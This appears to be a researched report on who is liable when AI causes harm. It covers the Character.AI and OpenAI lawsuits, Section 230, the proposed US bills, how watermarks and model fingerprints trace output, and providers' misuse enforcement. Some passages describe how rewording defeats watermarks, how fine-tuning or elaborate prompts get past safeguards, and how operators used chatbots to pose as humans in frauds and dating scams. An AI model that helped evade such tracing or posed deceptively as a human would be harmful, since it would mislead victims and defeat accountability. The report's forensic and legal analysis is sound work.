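The judge said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had already published. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. The alleged defect was that the characters seemed too human, which led Sewell to give their words too much meaning.

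The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. This requires actual knowledge and substantial help, so ignoring warning signs is not enough. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on internal reports in which Google employees had described the dangers of LaMDA. On substantial help, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack. Those companies had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. The industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) supported Google's request for an immediate appeal, citing *Taamneh* to argue that selling cloud services should not create this liability.

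Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thought the ruling was dangerous for the whole industry. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he worried that any company supplying a model for someone else's product might become strictly liable for harm the product causes. He thought model makers would then stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would concentrate the industry further.

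His worry is partly justified. Ordinary API access would probably not be enough to make a provider liable under the second situation in the list. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company that helped a carmaker design its car seats had still not "substantially participated" in putting them into the car. But under the first situation, a provider can be liable without helping design the product, if its model was defective when it left the provider's hands. That risk is narrower than the one Goldman describes, because a toymaker's bad choice of model or settings would not make the model defective.

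Neither theory reached a trial. The judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true at this stage, and Google had not yet presented evidence, which might have shown, for example, that someone had fixed the problems its employees found. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they leave the next court without a decision on whether a supplier like Google is liable.

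### Section 230 and free speech

A defendant's first defence is often Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore usually has to sue the person who wrote it. A chatbot's reply does not fit the rule easily, because the model generates the words. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested that generative AI would probably fall outside the protection.

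Henderson also points out a perverse incentive. The more a company shapes its model's answers, even to make them safer, the weaker its argument that the content came from someone else, so a company that wanted immunity might prefer a system that only stitches together other people's text.

Plaintiffs also avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of its content. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had become addicted to social media, after her lawyers focused on features that kept her using it. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* treats the verdict as a sign that the Section 230 defence is weakening.

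The constitutional right to free speech is a harder obstacle. Henderson and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argue that the First Amendment probably protects much of what chatbots produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. The judge in *Garcia* agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman called her refusal clearly wrong, arguing that stringing words together is speech. Joshi's lawyers now face a similar defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports their reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

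Goldman is probably right that chatbot output is speech in the ordinary sense, but that does not settle who should pay for the harm it causes. Judges still have to choose whether to treat it more like the ideas in a book or more like a tool. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

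A chatbot can be much like a book when a user asks it for an essay on mushrooms, and more like an instrument when a user photographs a mushroom and asks whether to eat it. The court in *Garcia* drew a similar line, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman objects that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says. That objection is weaker for features like age checks, which a court can examine without reading any conversations, than for a claim that a character was too affectionate.

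### Causation and the people in between

Whether a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the act, and courts can describe the same crime broadly or narrowly. OpenAI could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence, since it trains its models to refuse them. It would say it could not foresee this attack by this student. The broader description helps plaintiffs more, because a company can take precautions against a type of misuse without knowing who will attempt it.

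Someone who modifies a model may also break the chain between its provider and the harm. Henderson notes that a provider could argue that the wrongdoer got past its safeguards by fine-tuning the model or using elaborate prompts. That argument is good if the safeguards were hard to get past, but weaker if the provider knew that anyone with a modest budget could do it.

Plaintiffs must also show that the output made a difference. Most of what the Florida State student allegedly learned from ChatGPT was available from a search engine or a gun's manual, so OpenAI can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Joshi's strongest answer is probably that the conversations encouraged the student, which a manual cannot do. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had blamed social media for his problems, so a jury would have had to separate the app's effect from other influences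 on him.

The plaintiffs in these cases knew which model was involved because ChatGPT and Character.AI run on companies' servers that keep records. Someone harmed through an open-weight model on a private computer may have no log and may not know whom to sue. Market-share liability could help that person only if a court extended it from makers of identical pills to developers of very different models.

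### Who pays under the new bills

Legislators have proposed several ways around these obstacles. The proposals differ on whether a provider is liable for harm that occurs through a deployer's product and whether the provider can shift the cost to the deployer by contract.

| Proposal | Status | Does the provider pay for harm through a deployer? | Can a contract shift the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
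| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Only if another law makes it liable | Yes, as before |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill, September 2025 | Yes, if its system was defective | Partly, because the bill bars some terms |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Draft for state legislatures | Yes, if its model was defective and helped to cause the harm | The provider cannot demand an indemnity |
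| Hawley–Murphy bill | US Senate bill, October 2026 | Only for its own reckless design, in hacking cases | Possibly, between the companies |
| CLAIM Act | US House draft, October 2026 | It would be easier to sue developers over harm by agents | Possibly, between the companies |

AB 316 is the narrowest. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in a California court, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. The law does not create a new claim or restrict indemnities.

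The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. Deployers that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it would be treated as developers. The bill would also bar developers from using contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Lawyers would dispute whether this ban covers indemnities, which leave the victim's claim intact and only change which company bears the loss.

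The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* answers these questions most fully. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, and anyone in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm can owe the victim the full amount. The developer is not liable if it proves that someone else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

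This last clause matters most for open weights. People are known to remove safeguards from downloaded models, so a developer that publishes frontier weights would often remain liable for the altered copies. Supporters can reply that only the developer can decide not to publish. The drawback is that many companies would stop releasing such models, even to people who use them well. The bill covers only models that could cause death or other severe harm if they ran without human control, and it is unclear whether the small model in a cheap toy would qualify.

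Its ban on indemnities would change less than it seems to. Suppose a victim wins $500,000, the court finds the deployer responsible for 60% of the harm, and the victim collects everything from the provider. The bill still lets the provider recover the deployer's share:

| Deployer | Provider's final cost under the model bill | Provider's final cost with a full indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker with $50,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
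| Large bank | $200,000 | $0 |

The ban therefore matters only for deployers that can pay, like the bank, which also has the lawyers to negotiate its own contract. The argument for the ban is that the provider still bears some of the cost in those cases, so it has a reason to fix the defects only it can find.

The model bill's rule on records may do more. A developer would have to keep test results and logs of its model's behaviour for at least six years. If it could not produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. Unlike the EU's directive, the bill would itself create the duty to keep logs.

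The two newest proposals in Congress respond to the summer's hacking incidents. Hawley said his bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal hacking penalties can apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He introduced it with Democrat Chris Murphy, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill would address the gap left by the Ninth Circuit's reading but would not help a child injured by a toy.

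Recklessness is also a demanding standard because it usually means ignoring a known risk. Companies can therefore benefit from not looking for risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law in these cases and urged them to make developers strictly liable.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. A victim who never signed the provider's terms is not bound by them, but the provider could still pass the cost to the deployer through an indemnity clause unless Congress forbids such clauses.

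Any of the federal bills would have to get past a White House that prefers voluntary commitments. AI executives signed safety commitments there on 29 September, the day Hawley announced his plan. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which gives an injured person no legal basis to sue.

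## Technical experiments: can a harmful output be traced to its model?

When a victim does not know which provider's model an app uses, an investigator can look for a record of the conversation, a hidden mark in the text, or similarities between the app's model and known models.

### Account logs and agent identifiers

When an application sends a request to a hosted model, it includes a key, a code that identifies the customer's account. The provider can store the key with the time, the text it received and the text it sent back. Suppose a victim's phone shows a 60-word reply that arrived at 2:32 pm. If a provider's log contains the same 60 words at the same minute, there is little doubt which model generated them and which account requested them.

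The account may still not belong to the person responsible. A software firm that resells access to hundreds of small businesses may appear in the provider's log as a single customer, and only the firm's own records would show which business sent the request. A fraudster may also have opened the account under a false name.

AI agents make tracing harder because they act on other companies' systems, for example by booking flights or moving money. Engineers have written standards for agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, which governs how they connect to tools and data. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that these standards can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a public registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. Fraudsters would have no reason to register honestly, but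 a bank could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several candidates are often about equally good. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses a secret key to make these choices. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the key's pattern.

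The simplest kind is the green-list watermark. At each step, the key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a favoured "green" part and the rest, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. A person writing without the key uses green words only as often as chance predicts. The detector counts them and calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours, and g is the number of favoured words in the text. The score measures how far the count exceeds what chance predicts, in units of its usual random variation (the standard deviation). For a 200-word text and a key that favours a quarter of the vocabulary:

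1. Chance predicts 0.25 × 200 = 50 favoured words.
2. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1 words.
3. The detector finds 80 favoured words, 30 more than expected.
4. The score is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9.

An unmarked text of this length would score that high less than once in 400,000 tries, assuming each word is an independent draw. If the detector flagged every text scoring 4 or more, it would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 16,000.

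Short texts give weaker evidence. If the same 40% of words were green in a 50-word message, it would contain 20 green words, compared with 12.5 expected by chance, and the score would be only 2.4. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone reworded half of the 200-word text, about 40 of the original green words would remain and about 25 of the new words would be green by chance, for a total of 65 and the same score of 2.4.

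Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model draws several candidate words in its usual proportions, the key gives each a number, and the candidates are compared in rounds by their numbers until one is left. The detector averages the numbers of the chosen words. In the standard setting, this does not change the quality of any single answer, because every candidate is a word the model might have chosen anyway.

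### How often detectors find the mark

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. Each model answered about 500 questions with and without the watermark. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked answers. At that setting, it flagged 39% of marked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400.

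The detector did little better than chance on computer code, where the model has few free choices. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. A watermark would therefore be a poor way to trace a malicious program. A trained detector might do better than the simple one the researchers used. They couldn't test Claude or Gemini, because the companies hold the keys.

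Results on shorter texts were worse. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarks on 30 texts each, all 50 tokens long. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the unedited marked texts. The researchers then had a small model reword the texts and kept only the versions that preserved the meaning. Among rewordings of texts that a detector had originally caught, the detectors missed two of the watermarks every time and SynthID-Text in 58 of 59 cases. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 reworded human texts as watermarked, including a standard typing-test sentence.

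A 50-token test is harsh, since the EU's code of practice on marking AI content calls for watermarks only on texts longer than 200 tokens, according to *Watermarking* (2026). The effect of rewording also depends on the detector. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that, after one paraphrase, a standard z-score detector found 42% of watermarked texts and a newer detector found 84%, both with a 1% false alarm rate.

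False alarms are easier to control on longer texts. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that its main watermark detector kept false alarms within a preset limit on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For texts of a few hundred words, the greater risk is that the detector misses a real watermark.

### What the mark identifies, and who can check it

A watermark in Claude's text indicates that Claude probably wrote or edited some of it. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation, so an investigator can use it to trace text to the provider but not to the customer. Outsiders cannot confirm this. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key detects the watermark, and no outside test would reveal it.

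Some watermarks are meant to carry a short message, which could be an account number. This would make it easier to trace fraud, but also to unmask a whistleblower who had used the model to draft a letter. Mistakes would be more serious too, because a false reading could lead to a particular customer being accused. *XMark* (2026) notes that software for reading such messages can find one in unmarked text, and that researchers have paid little attention to the problem. A provider can identify the customer from its account logs without putting an identifier in every published text.

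Most people cannot run a detector, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, the media and independent researchers as examples of organisations eligible for its detector, but not private individuals with a legal claim. The EU code lets providers restrict access to weak text detectors if verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them. It also requires digitally signed results and, by 2 February 2027, detection that works across providers. If cross-provider detection works, an investigator would not have to ask each company separately.

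The provider would still control its own key and decide what score counts as a match, even if it were the defendant. Nemecek and colleagues propose that accredited auditors examine how providers manage keys, and that people have a way to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.

A positive result can also point to the wrong company. If a developer trains a new model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation, the new model may pick up traces of Claude's watermark. Tamim and Khan note that a mark may come from distillation or deliberate forgery instead of the marked model itself. A negative result doesn't clear a provider either, because the text may have been too short or heavily reworded.

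### Matching a suspect model to its parent

If the app is still running, an investigator can prompt its model and compare the answers with those of known models. The aim is to find a fingerprint, a detectable trait that identifies the model or the one it was derived from. Similarly, a teacher might suspect copying when two exam papers contain the same rare mistakes.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, built a test that looks for shared mistakes:

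1. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model, changing the order of the options.
2. They kept questions that it answered wrongly, but consistently and confidently.
3. They favoured questions on which an unrelated model did not make the same mistake, and selected the best 40.
4. They asked the suspect model those 40 questions, again in several orders, and counted how often it gave the original model's answers.

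In one example, a further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched the original on 10.

The full test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The related models included versions that developers had trained further, merged with other models, compressed or distilled. At a setting that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs (about seven), the test found 87.8% of the related pairs (about 86). Four earlier methods found between 7% and 19%, with the method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) finding 7%.

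The gap was much smaller when the researchers gave every model plain prompts without chat formatting, with Stemma finding 90% of related pairs and the best earlier method 82%. Stemma's main advantage is therefore that it still works when apps add their own instructions and formatting. But it counts an unreadable answer as a mismatch, so an investment chatbot that refuses to discuss chemistry could look unrelated to its true parent. The tested models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to defeat the test.

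*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different trait. A model tends to remember text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model remembers the provider's training examples better the later the provider used them, it probably derives from the provider's model. Providers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance, and the test calculates that probability. The probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 further-trained versions of open models tested.

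This test also avoids a weakness of fingerprints that compare models' answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent model and its offspring. But the test works only if the provider has kept a record of its training order and will use or share it. A provider has a reason to do so when it wants to prove that someone copied its model, but not when it faces a lawsuit over a fraud.

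The table compares the main methods:

| Method | Rewording the output | Further training or merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account logs | The original stays in the log but is harder to match | Work if the provider hosts the changed model | May record the requests that collected the training examples, but not the new model's output |
| Text watermark | Often too weak to detect | Absent unless whoever runs the new model adds one | May leave traces in the new model |
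| Fingerprint | Matters little, because the investigator compares choices, not wording | Usually survives in published tests | May survive; Stemma's overall result includes such models |

### False matches among many candidates

A 1% false positive rate applies to every comparison, so false matches add up when an investigator tests many models. Suppose an investigator compares the app's model with 500 candidates, one of which is the true parent. The test would wrongly match about five of the other 499. If it performed as well as Stemma, it would have an 88% chance of matching the true parent. Any single match would therefore have only about a 15% chance of being correct.

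To keep the expected number of false matches at 0.05 across all 500 comparisons, the false-match rate for each would have to be about one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs are too few to show whether a test is that accurate.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests candidate models together. It checks whether the closest candidate stands out from the pool more than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to a list, removes it from the pool and repeats the test until no candidate stands out. In the paper's benchmark of 455 models, the method found both true ancestors among 50 candidates 96% of the time, and the list averaged 2.1 models. Methods that tested one candidate at a time became less accurate as the pool grew.

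Joint testing has its own difficulties. The method used up to 100,000 prompts, and an app's operator might notice even a fraction of them. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger pools were more likely to contain models from the same family that resembled the true parent.

Ordinary evidence can make a match much more convincing by narrowing the list of candidate models. If the app's bills show payments to a cloud service that offers five models, the test would produce only 0.04 false matches on average, and a match would be about 96% likely to be correct.

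### Tracing a fraud through a hosted model

Suppose a fraudster builds a chatbot on a hosted model for an investment app. The chatbot poses as a human adviser and persuades Helen, a retired teacher who downloaded the app, to transfer $40,000 to an account that the fraudster empties the same day.

| Link | Record needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The messages with their times, and proof of the transfer | Helen and her bank |
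| Application | The conversation as the app's server stored it | The fraudster or the company hosting the app |
| Deployer | The name and payment details behind the app | The app store, the hosting company and banks |
| Account | The key that the app used, and the bills for it | The fraudster and the provider, or a reseller |
| Provider | The request and reply, with any safety warnings on the account | The provider |

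Helen holds only the first record. Police or a court could order the app store to identify the app's owner, but the name may be false, and the fraudster will not volunteer the bills. Public information is unlikely to supply the missing records. Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain using more than 13,000 public documents, and warn that such documents omit private deals. Like maize from a local trader, a model's output can reach the victim with no sign of its source.

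Investigators could instead ask each likely provider to search its logs for the chatbot's messages, since Helen has their exact words and times. A watermark could show which provider to ask first. The messages may be too short to test for a watermark individually, but months of them could add up to thousands of words. Rewording is also less of a problem than with published text, because Helen received the chatbot's words directly, unless the fraudster used software to reword them first.

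A match would also reveal the fraudster's instructions to the model. If the fraudster told it to pose as a licensed adviser and press elderly customers for money, Helen's lawyer would have evidence that the provider had received the plan in writing.

The search fails if the provider has deleted its logs. For example, if it keeps them for 30 days and Helen discovers the fraud after three months, the provider's billing records may show that the app was a customer, but not which messages the model wrote.

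### The same fraud with an open-weight model

Now suppose the fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. Helen's messages, the app store's records and the hosting company's bills may still lead police to the fraudster. But the fraudster never needed an account with the model's provider, so the provider has no log of the conversation. The output will not carry the provider's watermark unless the fraudster's software adds it.

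If police seize the server before the fraudster wipes it, they can examine the model file. If they can't get the file but the app is still running, they can use a fingerprint test. If the app is gone too, they have only Helen's messages.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for cases where only the text is available. The first searches the text for phrases from the provider's training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than Helen is likely to have. The second can work with a few hundred tokens, but the provider must repeat the last part of its training, perhaps 1%, with the data in a different order. If the original training cost $50 million, each repeat would cost about $500,000, and the test needs several. No one would spend that much to recover $40,000, but a government might after a disaster.

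Even a successful test would identify only the original model, not the person who trained it further or removed its safeguards.

### What a court would accept

In an ordinary civil case, Helen has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. A matching log entry would easily meet that standard, and American courts routinely admit records that a business keeps in the normal course of its work. A fingerprint match among 500 unknown candidates would probably be wrong, so it would not meet the standard. The same match among five candidates could meet it if other evidence showed that the true model was one of them. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so even a 96% chance might be too low without supporting evidence.

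American federal judges also decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely experts accept it. Tamim and Khan concluded that all three watermarks they tested met the criteria for testing and peer review but failed those for error rates and standards. Experts accept watermarks in research but not yet in forensic work.

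That verdict may be too harsh for long, unedited texts, because a detector's false-alarm rate can be measured and kept low. A detector that misses most marked texts can still be right when it flags one. But an expert witness would need error rates for the length and type of text in the case, and providers have not published them for the detectors they run. Zhang and colleagues also warn against using their fingerprint as the sole basis for accusing or punishing anyone.

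Europe's new disclosure rules would not help Helen obtain a provider's logs, because they do not cover purely financial losses. Tracing would also have to succeed often enough to change how providers behave, about 28% of the time in the earlier worked example. Watermark tests on 200-token texts detect watermarks more often than that, but to win a claim Helen would still have to get access to the detector and prove that the provider was at fault.

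## What deployed AI systems show about providers' knowledge and enforcement

Helen could trace the fraudster's chatbot only if a provider had kept the right log and was willing to search it. Many legal claims against a provider also depend on what it knew or could have foreseen. Public business documents, a yearly scorecard and the providers' own reports on misuse partly show how much providers know about their customers and what they do when they find abuse.

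### A map of who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues started their map of the AI supply chain with 36 model providers, from OpenAI and Google to small firms such as Reka. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for news of each provider's partnerships, deals and investments. They then used a language model to read the pages and list the relationships it found, such as one company supplying a model to another. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand. Every detail was correct in 45 entries, one entry gave the wrong status for a deal, and they could not verify the other four.

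The map covers about 9,700 organisations. Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, the best-connected 10% hold 80% of the ties. The part of the network that concerns models has 1,204 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. Concentration has grown even as more companies have joined.

This supports the idea that a rule for a few providers would reach much of the chain, though the map has biases in both directions. It counts a small trial the same as a contract worth billions, and the researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration. But they began their search with the large providers, which may make those companies look more central than they are. About 80% of the ties appear in only one document in any given month, and the map misses any deal that no journalist or press officer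 wrote about. It will therefore rarely include a toymaker that opens an account with a credit card.

The map also shows that a provider's customers are often suppliers themselves. It lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, and IBM as renting OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. Counting only supply relationships, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. OpenAI may know its direct customers well but know little about their customers, much as a feed mill knows its maize collectors better than it knows the farmers.

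### What providers disclose about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. Seven companies filed reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the scores.

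The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, so the fall does not mean that companies became that much more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed much more about their rules than about what customers do:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protections for businesses that build on the model | 75% |
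| Usage policy and its enforcement | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How much people use it, and for what | 25% |

All 13 companies publish lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but none gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Six of them, including Google and Meta, scored zero in the last row.

The index measures what providers disclose, which may differ from what they know. Google may know a great deal about how people use its models and publish little of it. IBM and Writer, which sell AI mainly to businesses, had the highest scores on the last row, yet both say they lack information from deployers about how much they use the models and for what purposes. The index gives credit to a company that admits such a gap and names whoever holds the information, so a provider can score high despite lacking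 that information itself.

The scores also predate the EU's power to fine model providers, which began in August 2026. But the AI Act mainly requires disclosure to regulators and to firms that build on a model, so it may do little to help an injured person find out which model a toy used.

### Customers whose text the provider does not keep

A provider may have good reasons to know less. A hospital that sends patients' notes to a hosted model may insist that the provider delete each request as soon as the model has answered it. The provider can still scan each request as it arrives and refuse dangerous ones, but nobody can search the requests later. If Helen's fraudster had this arrangement, the log search would fail even on the first day.

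The deployer could keep the log instead, as EU law will require for high-risk systems. This works if the deployer is an honest hospital, but not if it is a fraudster. As a compromise, the provider could delete the text but keep the account name, the time and any safety warning. An investigator could then learn, without reading any patient's notes, that one account had triggered 40 fraud warnings in a month. The record could show that the provider had reason to look more closely, though it would not prove which words Helen received.

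### Usage policies as pledges

An AI provider's usage policy is a promise not to sell to certain customers, much like a grain trader's pledge not to buy from certain farms. In both cases the company writes the rule and decides who has broken it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates what these rules cover with cases from December 2025 to August 2026 under seven headings: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic also refuses customers in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule against distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic argues that it is a safety rule because a model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

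Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds abuse: automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds user reports for services covered by that act. An investigation can also start with something the model wrote. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company was looking into AI-written social media posts when it uncovered a wider operation around a supposed think tank in Israel, which people in Russia were using ChatGPT to promote. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

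Some schemes are hard to detect because each message looks harmless. One operator used Claude to play fake people on a network of more than 20 dating app variants. Users saw about three AI profiles for every real person and could not tell which was which. They paid to keep chatting, and hired workers handled the video calls. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says that the operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app and that no single exchange revealed the deception. Other companies' models suggested replies for the hired workers and made the profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the scheme.

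A filter that checks one message at a time will miss a fraud like this. To find it, someone has to compare accounts, payments and the apps themselves. That costs more than filtering, and it can't be done for customers whose text the provider deletes.

Anthropic punishes violations of its rules with a warning, a suspension or the loss of the account. Hopkins and colleagues separate four responses to harm from AI: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates the victim and prevention keeps it from happening. A ban is recourse, and it returns nothing to the people who paid to talk to invented partners.

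How much a ban deters other customers depends on how easily they can replace the model. Hopkins and colleagues note that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move. The threat of a ban therefore has some force against a bank that has spent a year adapting its software, but very little against a toymaker like FoloToy, whose customers could switch Kumma to another model on a web page.

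No outsider routinely checks these decisions. Brazil's soy traders all consulted one list of violators, based partly on government satellite data, whereas AI providers share warnings case by case. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps and gave details to Apple and Google, whose app stores had carried them, but it chose what to share and with whom.

### What the providers' figures leave out

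Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

The jump could reflect more abuse, better detection or a wider definition. The earlier page referred only to breaches of the usage policy, while the later one also mentions the terms of service and the rules on countries. Punjab's count of farm fires was similarly hard to interpret in 2026, when it rose after officials changed how they monitored burning.

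In the second half of 2025, about 52,000 of the customers Anthropic had banned (3.6%) appealed, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. So few reversals could mean that most of the bans were right, but some wrongly banned customers may not have appealed, and Anthropic reviews its own decisions.

The totals do not show how many banned accounts belonged to businesses that built products on Claude. One toymaker that uses Claude carelessly may matter more to the public than a million throwaway accounts. Detailed evidence covers only a tiny share of bans. For a study of hackers' methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and for which it had enough information. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the accounts it banned in that period.

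Providers also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic calls those in its September 2026 report the most notable and novel, not typical. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities, all of them deliberate crimes. None of the seven headings in the 2026 report would cover a company that carelessly puts an adult chatbot in a teddy bear, and a consumer group, not OpenAI, exposed Kumma. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how well providers catch carelessness, which may be the more common problem among ordinary deployers.

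Outsiders cannot check most of the findings because the evidence is in the provider's logs. This matters most when a provider accuses a competitor, as when Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. An auditor with access to a random sample of accounts could estimate how much abuse the provider misses, which a list of successful investigations cannot show.

The reports still have legal value, because a provider that has described a type of fraud cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. This may make providers less open. The companies in the transparency index disclosed less about their models' risks (32%) than about their capabilities (40%), and Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason. If every provider had a duty to report serious misuse, the more open ones would at least not be the only ones at legal risk.

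### Contracts that pass the cost downstream

Every company in the index also publishes terms of use. Wan and colleagues note that these terms specify how liability passes between developers, deployers and users, and that publishing them can help a developer defend itself in court.

Besides an indemnity, a provider can use a liability cap, which limits what it owes its customer. Suppose a toymaker pays a provider $3,000 a year under terms that cap the provider's liability at one year's fees. A fault in the model injures a child, and the child's family wins $500,000 from the toymaker. Even if the fault was entirely the provider's, the toymaker can recover only $3,000 under the contract. If the contract also included an indemnity and the family sued the provider directly, the toymaker might have to reimburse the provider.

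The cap does not bind the family, but someone who signs up for a provider's own chatbot accepts its terms, and the provider may try to enforce them. Some of the American bills would restrict such clauses.

Providers can reasonably answer that they charge little and cannot inspect every product. A liability cap keeps a customer who pays $3,000 from exposing the provider to a $500,000 risk. But the terms are likely to be harshest for the customers least able to judge a model. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large business users can influence providers. A bank may therefore negotiate a higher cap, while a small toymaker usually has to accept the terms or go elsewhere.

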